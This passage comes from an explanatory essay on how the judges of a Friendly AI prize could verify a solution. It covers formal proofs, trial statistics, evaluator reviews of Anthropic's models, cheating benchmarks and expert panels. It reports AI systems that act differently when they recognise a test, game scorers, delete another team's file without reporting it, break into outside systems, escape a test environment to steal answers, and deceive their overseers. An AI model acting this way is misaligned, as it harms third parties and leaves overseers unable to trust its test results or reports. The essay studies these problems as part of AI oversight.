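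That cost has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test tries only some inputs, so Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that the test programs would finish without a crash or a memory error on every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes.

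OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is more than 30 lines of proof per instruction, which no human team would have written. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression method, follows the published standard.

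A week later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released what they believe is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, the simpler design that Anthropic's project used. Both projects worked on the compiled program rather than the source code, so a mistake in the compiler can't invalidate the result.

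These strong results matter for a prize because if a sponsor can write down a property of an ordinary program, an AI now has a fair chance of proving it or finding out why it is false. The proofs also show what a specification can leave out. A library that ignored its input and returned at once would never crash, so it would satisfy the no-crash property. This is unlikely to fool anyone, because programmers know what the libraries are for and have other tests to check that they do it.

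Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to choosing the model, the assumptions and the specification because proofs have become easier to produce. Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), is optimistic about the technique but doesn't feel much more confident in a system after hearing that it was "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the phrase. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs get longer, and wants tools that help people inspect them. All three describe the gap between verification and validation.

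An advanced AI also differs from a compression library in that its behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short, and one could prove that it multiplies matrices correctly and never crashes. But that proof would hold whether the network was friendly or dangerous.

A proof can therefore show a prize's judges that a solution meets its formal specification (verification), but not that the specification is the right one (validation). Claude could start from fuzz tests because the libraries' programmers had already worked out what to try and what would count as a failure, which people would have to do first for Friendly AI.

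## Judging a system by testing it

A judge with no formal definition of Friendly AI could try testing the finished system many times and counting how often it does something bad. Somebody would still have to recognise bad acts, but judging them one at a time is much easier than defining "bad" for every case in advance. For example, a judge who can't say what is good for people can still fail a system that deletes a hospital's records. It is harder to say how much is proved when a system passes every test.

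### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and the system still passes every trial, the judge can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 1%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials.

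Running three million trials is practical if each is a short conversation that a computer can mark, but not if each takes a day or needs an expert to assess it. A rate of one in a million may also be far too high. At the 100 million requests a day imagined earlier, a judge would need about a trillion clean trials to expect no more than one catastrophe in ten years.

The 95% can be misread as the chance that the system is safe. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. Suppose 200 teams enter, one system never fails, and the other 199 fail 1% of the time. About ten of the flawed systems will also pass, so a system that passes has only about a 9% chance of being the one that never fails. That is hardly better than the result from the fallible judge who faced 200 claims earlier, but this judge can simply run more trials. After 900 trials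 each, the expected number of flawed systems with a clean record is about 0.02, so a system that still has one is almost certainly the one that never fails. No other kind of judge can reduce false acceptances just by repeating the same procedure. But the arithmetic only works if the trials are independent and resemble the system's real use.

### When the system knows it is a test

Trials are often less independent than they look. Three million trials that reword the same 300 situations may provide little more evidence than 300 trials. Even if the trials resemble 99% of what the system will meet in use, it could still fail every time in the other 1%, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal this. For Friendly AI, that 1% would probably include the cases people worry about most, such as those in which nobody can switch the system off any longer.

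A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Let *r* be the share of trials that it recognises, and suppose it behaves perfectly in those. The judge can then learn how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real only from the other *n*(1 − *r*) trials, so the upper limit on its failure rate in such situations rises to about 3/[*n*(1 − *r*)].

| Clean trials | None recognised | 90% recognised | 99% recognised |
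|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

If the system recognises every trial, the record is worthless however long it is. The judge also doesn't know *r*, and a system trying to pass would have a reason to hide it.

Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Evaluators have qualified their conclusions because of this ability. In March 2026 METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developers. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists as one of its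 limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured setup had left it on the open internet. If Claude believed what it was told, a judge would find it hard to tell whether the fault lay in its goals or in the test.

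The incidents were also rare. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three, or about one in every 47,000. A judge who read 300 of those transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all three. The search had missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

### A driving test for values

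A few well-chosen questions might replace the three million trials. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues set out to design a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a robotics dissertation, credits them with formally introducing the problem of verifying alignment. Earlier researchers had tried to train robots to match a person's values, but their methods didn't include a way to check whether the training had succeeded.

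The definition starts with a reward function, which scores every situation by the person's values. For each situation *s*, let best(*s*) be the highest total score that any behaviour could expect to collect from there, and robot(*s*) the total that the robot's actual behaviour can expect. The robot is aligned to within ε if

best(*s*) − robot(*s*) ≤ ε for every situation *s*,

and exactly aligned if ε is zero. The aim is to find the shortest test that keeps false acceptances and false rejections below chosen limits.

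A short test is possible because of two assumptions. The robot always does whatever scores best by its own values, and those values are a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. In an invented example, the owner of a delivery robot counts each minute of delay as −1 and each broken vase as −10. The owner knows that the robot's values depend only on delay and broken vases, but doesn't know the weights. In this building, avoiding a vase always takes a four-minute detour. The owner needs to ask only whether the robot prefers to arrive sooner and whether it would take a four-minute detour to save a vase. If it answers yes to both, it will behave exactly as the owner wants, even if it counts a broken vase as only −5.

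Each question divides the possible weights in two, and the answer rules out one side. Brown and colleagues calculate which divisions leave only weights that lead to the right behaviour, then drop every question whose answer follows from the others. On a small simulated island, where a robot had to reach a goal without going into the water, two questions about which route it preferred were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions.

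People can't usually write down their values as weights, so the researchers also built tests from people's choices between pairs of manoeuvres in a driving simulator. When a computer with known values made the choices, the best tests, including one with only six questions, classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate, which is respectable for a first attempt but far too low for a prize. If the test misjudged good and bad robots at the same rate, about 56 of the 199 flawed entries in the earlier example would pass.

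The test also depends on the building. Suppose the owner moves the delivery robot somewhere with seven-minute detours. The owner would still want it to spare the vase, because breaking it loses ten points and the detour loses fewer, but a robot that counts a broken vase as −5 would now break it. Brown and colleagues prove that, in principle, two specially constructed environments are enough to check a robot's behaviour in every environment with the same situations and the same human values. But the tester must be able to construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in each. If a tester can only watch what a robot does, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that did the right thing once might act differently the next time in the same situation.

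The researchers call the shared features their biggest assumption, but argue that a feature can be arbitrarily complicated and that robots can learn to ask people about features they lack. The assumption is reasonable for a car in a simulator. For an advanced AI, somebody would first have to choose the person whose values define the correct answers, and then find the features in a network that nobody wrote by hand. The test also assumes that the robot's answers reflect how it will later act. An AI could work out which answers the examiner was looking for and give them, even if it would act differently after the test.

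### Four reasons to distrust a good result

Karnofsky, who had asked what result would merit a $1 billion prize, writes in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that he wishes AI safety were more like car safety. Manufacturers crash test cars, and the results predict real crashes fairly well. If a fault gets through, it usually causes a few accidents before the cars are recalled. He gives four reasons why tests of an advanced AI may be much less informative.

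He calls one the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered his doping. Suppose researchers change how they train an AI and then catch it deceiving people less often. The AI may have become more honest, but its test results would also improve if it had become better at deception or at judging when somebody would catch it.

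The King Lear problem is that people test an AI while they can still modify it or switch it off, but want to know how it will behave when they can't. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. People have no clean way to test an AI for such a change, because a realistic trial would involve giving it real power.

The lab mice problem is that researchers want to study abilities that present systems don't have, as if they were trying to learn human medicine from mice alone. The first contact problem is that even good results on AI systems about as capable as people might not carry over to far more capable systems, which might think in ways people can't follow.

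The lab mice problem has eased since Karnofsky wrote, as he expected. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it examined taking banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time. Researchers can now try out remedies on real AIs that break rules to reach a goal.

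Having more misbehaviour to study doesn't help much with the other three problems. Karnofsky suggests that researchers might detect deception by examining an AI's internal workings, or deter it with random audits. Both could help with the Armstrong problem, but audits would stop deterring an AI once it could ignore the auditors.

He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that fits a prize judge well. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designed. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want to steal the company. All of them have good reason to do well in the interview.

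### What METR could say about Anthropic's models

Outside evaluators already face a similar task. Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous rating was "very low". Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is among the models being assessed.

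In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

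A pocket calculator is also low-risk because of its limited abilities, but that wouldn't qualify it for a Friendly AI prize. A verdict that rests on a model's weakness also no longer applies once the developer builds a stronger one. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

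Showing that a model is weak is also getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For the next version, METR (2026) relied primarily on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. If Jurkovic and colleagues' reasoning is right, evaluators will need better evidence about a model's goals as it becomes harder to show what the model cannot do.

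Greater access has helped outside testers, but some of their evidence has been kept from the public. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's and that the company would have no veto over what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A losing entrant in a prize contest would probably not accept a ruling if the best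 evidence for it was secret.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These are fair objections to treating METR as the neutral party that a prize requires. They are less convincing as evidence that METR simply agrees with Anthropic, because METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 report.

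### Ranking systems by how often they cheat

METR weighed many kinds of evidence to reach one verdict, while a benchmark gives a narrower result that is easier to compare. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly.

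*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

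| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A company choosing an agent to look after its files has good reason to prefer one that cheats in 0.8% of runs to one that cheats in 62.8%. But no score in the table shows that an agent is aligned. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar jobs. Even a perfect record would prove less than the number of runs suggests, because repeating one scenario reveals little about how the agent would behave in others. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of possible jobs, a model that never cheated in any of them might still cheat in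 up to about 11% of the rest.

An AI can also be unfriendly while doing its job without cheating, like the casino's AI in the earlier example. Gray Swan separately measures flattery, manipulative design and resistance to people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, among other things. To pick a single winner, a judge would have to decide how much flattery is as bad as one deleted file, which again requires choosing values.

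Small amounts of cheating may still be a sign of larger problems. Cawley (2026) takes the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* from a report on the results. Some evidence supports the claim. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The absence of cheating on small tasks is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may have nothing to gain from cheating on them.

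Counts of cheating can also miss some of it. UK AISI, the British institute that caught all five models, used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook cases. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its counts cover only what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, a judge needs twice as many trials with no detected failures to establish the same upper limit on the failure rate.

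### What a test is good for

Once everyone has agreed on a test, the result is hard to argue with. Anyone with the materials can repeat it, and two judges with opposite views on morality will count the same number of deleted files. Gray Swan publishes its data and a list of changes, and invites people to report errors. A losing entrant could dispute a particular count without challenging anyone's philosophy. METR's reviews give more insight into Anthropic's models than any single score, but another group of reviewers might have read the same evidence differently.

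Repeatability conflicts with secrecy, though. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and Netflix and ARC Prize hid their answers for much the same reason. Capable entrants may still look for the answers. InternetUA also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A judge would have to protect the answers from the system under test as well as from the team that built it.

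Tests are most reliable when they find something, because one bad act is enough to fail a system. Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million to people who attack AI models in its public contests. The latest contest ran from November 16 to 27. In it, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to break their rules, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. The bound of 3/*n* doesn't apply to these attacks, because people choose each one hoping it will work. Such attacks are a much better guide than random trials to what determined opponents could do.

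A sponsor could therefore use tests to reject most of the 200 entries quickly and cheaply, and explain each rejection by citing what the system did. The survivors would include any genuine Friendly AI, provided the judge had counted the right things as failures. They would also include any system good enough at recognising tests to pass them, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't tell the two apart.

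## Whether experts can recognise a solution

If several entries pass every test and no theorem can show which is genuine, the sponsor has to ask experts. None of them has solved the problem, so the sponsor has to assume that they can recognise someone else's solution. Researchers have argued for years over whether they can.

### Checking and inventing

Everyday experience suggests that recognising a solution is easier than producing one. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people who can't program can still tell whether a program is useful to them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering the claim that people couldn't check alignment research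 done by AI, which many prize entries would now contain.

Christiano's argument assumes that alignment resembles those other fields, and that critics can find flaws in a proposal and explain them to a judge. He grants several points that weaken both assumptions. Researchers in most fields choose problems that look just within reach, but alignment researchers took up theirs because it was important, so nobody has made sure that it is soluble. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so commercial failure won't expose a wrong answer. An AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people wouldn't recognise even after studying its plan for a very long time. Christiano treats these as problems for research, and expects experiments on weaker systems to teach people a lot before a failure could be catastrophic.

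Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI publishes in an updated edition, makes two arguments against relying on experts to recognise a solution. The first concerns the researchers. Yudkowsky thinks the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. In his view, researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and nothing corrects them. A bridge collapse will eventually expose an engineer's wrong theory, but a wrong theory of how to align a very powerful AI can go undetected until somebody builds one. If he is right, nobody has been able to test the judgment of the people who would sit on a panel drawn from the field.

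Yudkowsky also argues that people couldn't foresee all the effects of a powerful AI's plans, because it will consider options they wouldn't think of and act in a world that nobody fully understands. If they could foresee all the effects, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that area. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from the drawings why the air comes out cold.

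Someone who doesn't understand how an air conditioner works can still recognise a working one by putting a hand in front of it. Trying out an AI may not be safe, however, and a dangerous system might behave well during the trial.

The second argument also applies only partly to a prize, because the judges would be approving a method for building AI, not each plan the AI later makes. A good method might be simple. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to ReLU, a component of neural networks that outputs the larger of its input and zero. Researchers took decades to adopt it in place of a more complicated component that worked worse. But once someone had suggested ReLU, they could train a network with each component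 and see which did better. If one of the 200 entries for a prize were a page from the textbook, the judges could not run a similar test to identify it.

### When somebody is trying to fool the judge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general premise that checking a solution is easier than inventing one. People often support the premise with a class of computing problems called NP, which includes guessing a password, where finding the right one is hard and checking a guess is easy. But computer scientists define NP as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anybody can write one, but Turing proved that no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops.

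Christiano replied that the judge doesn't have to accept borderline cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, the judge can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Rice's theorem is therefore a weak objection to a prize.

Wentworth thought the answer would fail against someone who was trying to fool the judge. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's software is secure, because a programmer can hide a weakness anywhere in a large program and the judge has to check all of it. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent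 to write papers under such a penalty either.

Christiano then argued that a security flaw may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it, because the finder can demonstrate the attack. He had looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. He asked for examples of flaws that were hard to recognise even then. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed. He suggested looking at jury trials, where one lawyer can explain what is wrong with the other's case and the jurors still can't tell who is right.

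Christiano has the stronger argument for software, because running the attack shows whether it works. But a prize panel is in some ways closer to a jury, which can't rerun the crime. Wentworth argues that evaluation is easy in fields such as mathematics and physics because people there have found exact concepts for what they study, and that alignment researchers haven't found theirs yet. Judging an alignment proposal therefore depends a good deal on whether experts can agree that an alleged flaw is real. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already tried to reach such agreement on one of Christiano's own proposals.

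### Two experts and one proposal

Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, was a way of building an AI more capable than its human teachers without losing their good intentions. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train an AI to imitate a trustworthy person who works on a task for up to a day.
2. Let many copies of the AI work together on a harder task, with each copy handling a small piece.
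3. Train a new AI to produce the group's answers by itself.
4. Replace the old copies with copies of the new AI and repeat.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) intersperses Yudkowsky's objections with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's most basic objection was that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He imagined copies that know only arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by the evening, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. Even if they did, no copy would understand what the group was doing, so none could tell whether the group was using the method for good or evil.

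Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning agents could do harm, but replied that harm results only from particular kinds of optimisation, which he hoped to keep out at every round. He wrote that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. Inventing Hessian-free optimisation couldn't be the test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of the time, so the two would first have to agree on an easier task at which Yudkowsky also expected the method to fail.

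Another objection was that an AI might add something to its work that nobody asked for. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a good person wouldn't add such a thing, which was why Yudkowsky found the proposal exciting. But an imitation that was only good enough that people couldn't tell the difference might do any harm they couldn't detect. Christiano thought perfect imitation was implausible and didn't rely on it. He wanted a more capable AI to inspect the weaker one's reasoning for side effects, and considered that a hard problem too.

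This exchange partly supports each side's view of judging. As Christiano's view predicts, it was fairly easy to find difficulties and get them accepted. He called Yudkowsky's points "legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with the description of them. But the two still disagreed about the proposal. Yudkowsky saw no consistent version in which everything worked, and complained that the answer to one objection tended to make another worse. Christiano thought he was making steady progress, and that rival approaches would run into most of the same problems. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considered the difficulties about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but couldn't see why.

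A security flaw is different because the attack either works or doesn't. With an alignment proposal, the judge also has to predict whether somebody could repair the flaw. Neither man was trying to fool the other, so Wentworth's problem of a dishonest entrant would be an additional difficulty.

Four years later they still disagreed. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists 27 disagreements, including one about which difficulties matter most. Christiano listed ten difficulties from a report by his own research group and thought that about half overlapped with Yudkowsky's list, while the other half were, if anything, more important. A panel that began by drawing up a checklist would therefore have had trouble agreeing on it.

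This case is limited evidence about how panels would perform. Iterated amplification was a research plan, and a finished system would come with experimental results that might have changed one of their minds. Christiano was also judging his own idea, which no prize would allow. He later became less optimistic about the plan, which brought the two views somewhat closer. Still, few people have understood an alignment proposal as well as these two understood this one, and they would have given a prize sponsor different rulings.

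### Requiring both to agree

The disagreement came up again in an online discussion of a plan to pay 1,000 AI researchers to work on alignment for three months, with a possible prize at the end. One participant predicted that an entrant would say "you can't prove my proposal won't work", the judge would reply "you can't prove your proposal will work", and they would end up arguing about whether advanced AI is dangerous by default. Another had seen proposals to pay the grand prize only if Yudkowsky and Christiano both agreed that somebody had solved alignment. This participant thought such a rule was better than none but "insufficiently legibly fair" for 1,000 outsiders.

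The objection is that entrants must be able to see that the judging is fair. Most of the 1,000 entrants would not already share the judges' view of the problem, so a rejected entrant couldn't tell whether the judges had found a flaw or merely disliked the approach. The Rethink Priorities study had raised the same worry.

A third participant suggested that the majority decision of a chosen panel be final, provided that entrants could ask the judges in advance what they would count as progress. Asking in advance would at least prevent surprises. Stating who has the burden of proof would also help. For a Friendly AI prize it should clearly be the entrant, since wrongly accepting a solution could do so much damage.

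The choice of voting rule also matters. The table uses invented figures, in which each judge accepts 80% of genuine solutions and 20% of flawed ones. In the third column, the judges make their mistakes independently. In the last column, one flawed entry in ten has a flaw that every judge misses. The judges' other mistakes are still independent but rarer than in the third column, so each judge still accepts 20% of flawed entries overall.

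| Rule | Genuine solutions accepted | Flawed ones accepted, independent mistakes | Flawed ones accepted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two judges | 64% | 4% | 11.1% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

If the judges' mistakes are independent, requiring all three to accept a claim cuts the false acceptance rate from 20% to 0.8%, but the panel also rejects nearly half of all genuine solutions. In the earlier pool of 200 claims with one genuine solution, a claim that all three accepted would have about a 24% chance of being genuine, compared with 2% for a claim that a single judge accepted.

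The shared blind spot removes most of this benefit. The panel of three now accepts 10.1% of flawed entries, and the chance that an accepted claim is genuine falls to about 2.5%. Adding judges with the same blind spot can never bring the acceptance rate for flawed entries below 10%, and each added judge makes it harder for a genuine solution to win.

Entrants would prefer a majority vote to a single judge or a unanimity rule. By the earlier formula, (*a* − *b*)*V*, being right is worth $600 million to an entrant if a single judge awards a $1 billion prize. With three judges who make mistakes independently, it is worth $792 million if a majority decides and $504 million if all three must agree. If the sponsor sets separate standards for the award and for deployment, a majority vote would suit the award and unanimity would suit deployment.

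Judges also differ in how hard they are to convince. Suppose one accepts 10% of genuine solutions and 1% of flawed ones, while the other accepts 70% and 20%. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, they accept 7% of genuine solutions and 0.2% of flawed ones. The stricter judge decides the outcome almost alone. With a $1 billion prize, submitting a genuine solution rather than a flawed one raises expected winnings by only $68 million.

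The best argument for pairing Yudkowsky with Christiano is that two people who disagree so much are less likely to miss the same flaw. But Christiano listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky as well as 27 disagreements, and an entry could exploit a mistake in any of the 19. Experts may also influence one another. In the discussion of Christiano's list, one researcher said they had privately written a similar list of objections to *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky asked why it had been private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. A panel can guard against this by having each judge submit a written verdict before the judges discuss the entry, which takes little effort.

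### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to let a panel decide whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed question with a great deal of money at stake. For years their partnership had a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019 to its apparent end.

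The charter's definition leaves open which work counts, how much of it is "most", and which humans the system has to outperform. Under a 2023 agreement that the press reported the following year, OpenAI would instead have achieved AGI when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is a number, but judging whether a system has the "ability" to reach it still requires a forecast. Profit is also a poor proxy for AGI, because a popular product could earn $100 billion without being able to do most human work.

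Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, although declaring it would benefit OpenAI at the expense of Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. According to OpenAI, the companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The panel's ruling would have affected several rights. For example, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless, which limited how much it could lose from a wrong ruling.

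Taking the decision away from an interested party was a clear improvement. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged, so one did exist, but outsiders couldn't check a ruling against it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the agreement was so opaque that a contractual dispute was almost inevitable.

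The companies changed the agreement before that could happen. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause has been dropped, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. The new terms depend on dates and sums of money, which a court can check.

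The question the panel would have faced came up about four months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Experts quoted by Information Age disagreed. One of them, Toby Walsh, said no single test for AGI exists yet and there probably never will be one.

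Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent this argument to the panel, with valuable rights depending on the answer. The companies have since dropped AGI from their contract, so people can now use the word as they like. They could drop it because they wanted to divide money and rights, which fixed dates do well enough, and didn't need to know whether OpenAI had built AGI. The sponsor of a Friendly AI prize can't use dates instead, because the sponsor wants to find out whether the AI is friendly.

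OpenAI has since been more open about a different group of outside experts. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It includes rules on cooling-off periods, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. A prize panel would need similar rules. The assessors' task is easier in one respect, because they can report mixed findings, while a prize panel has to say yes or no.

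### Lending the judges an AI

Judges could use AI systems to find flaws that they would miss themselves. Christiano distinguishes between finding a flaw and confirming one, so an AI could search the entry for mistakes and the judges could check only those it reports. This already works well in mathematics, where AI models quickly helped people find problems in Vakil's draft proof. If an AI exposed half of the flaws that all three judges miss, a unanimous panel would accept about 5% of flawed entries instead of the 10.1% in the table's last column.

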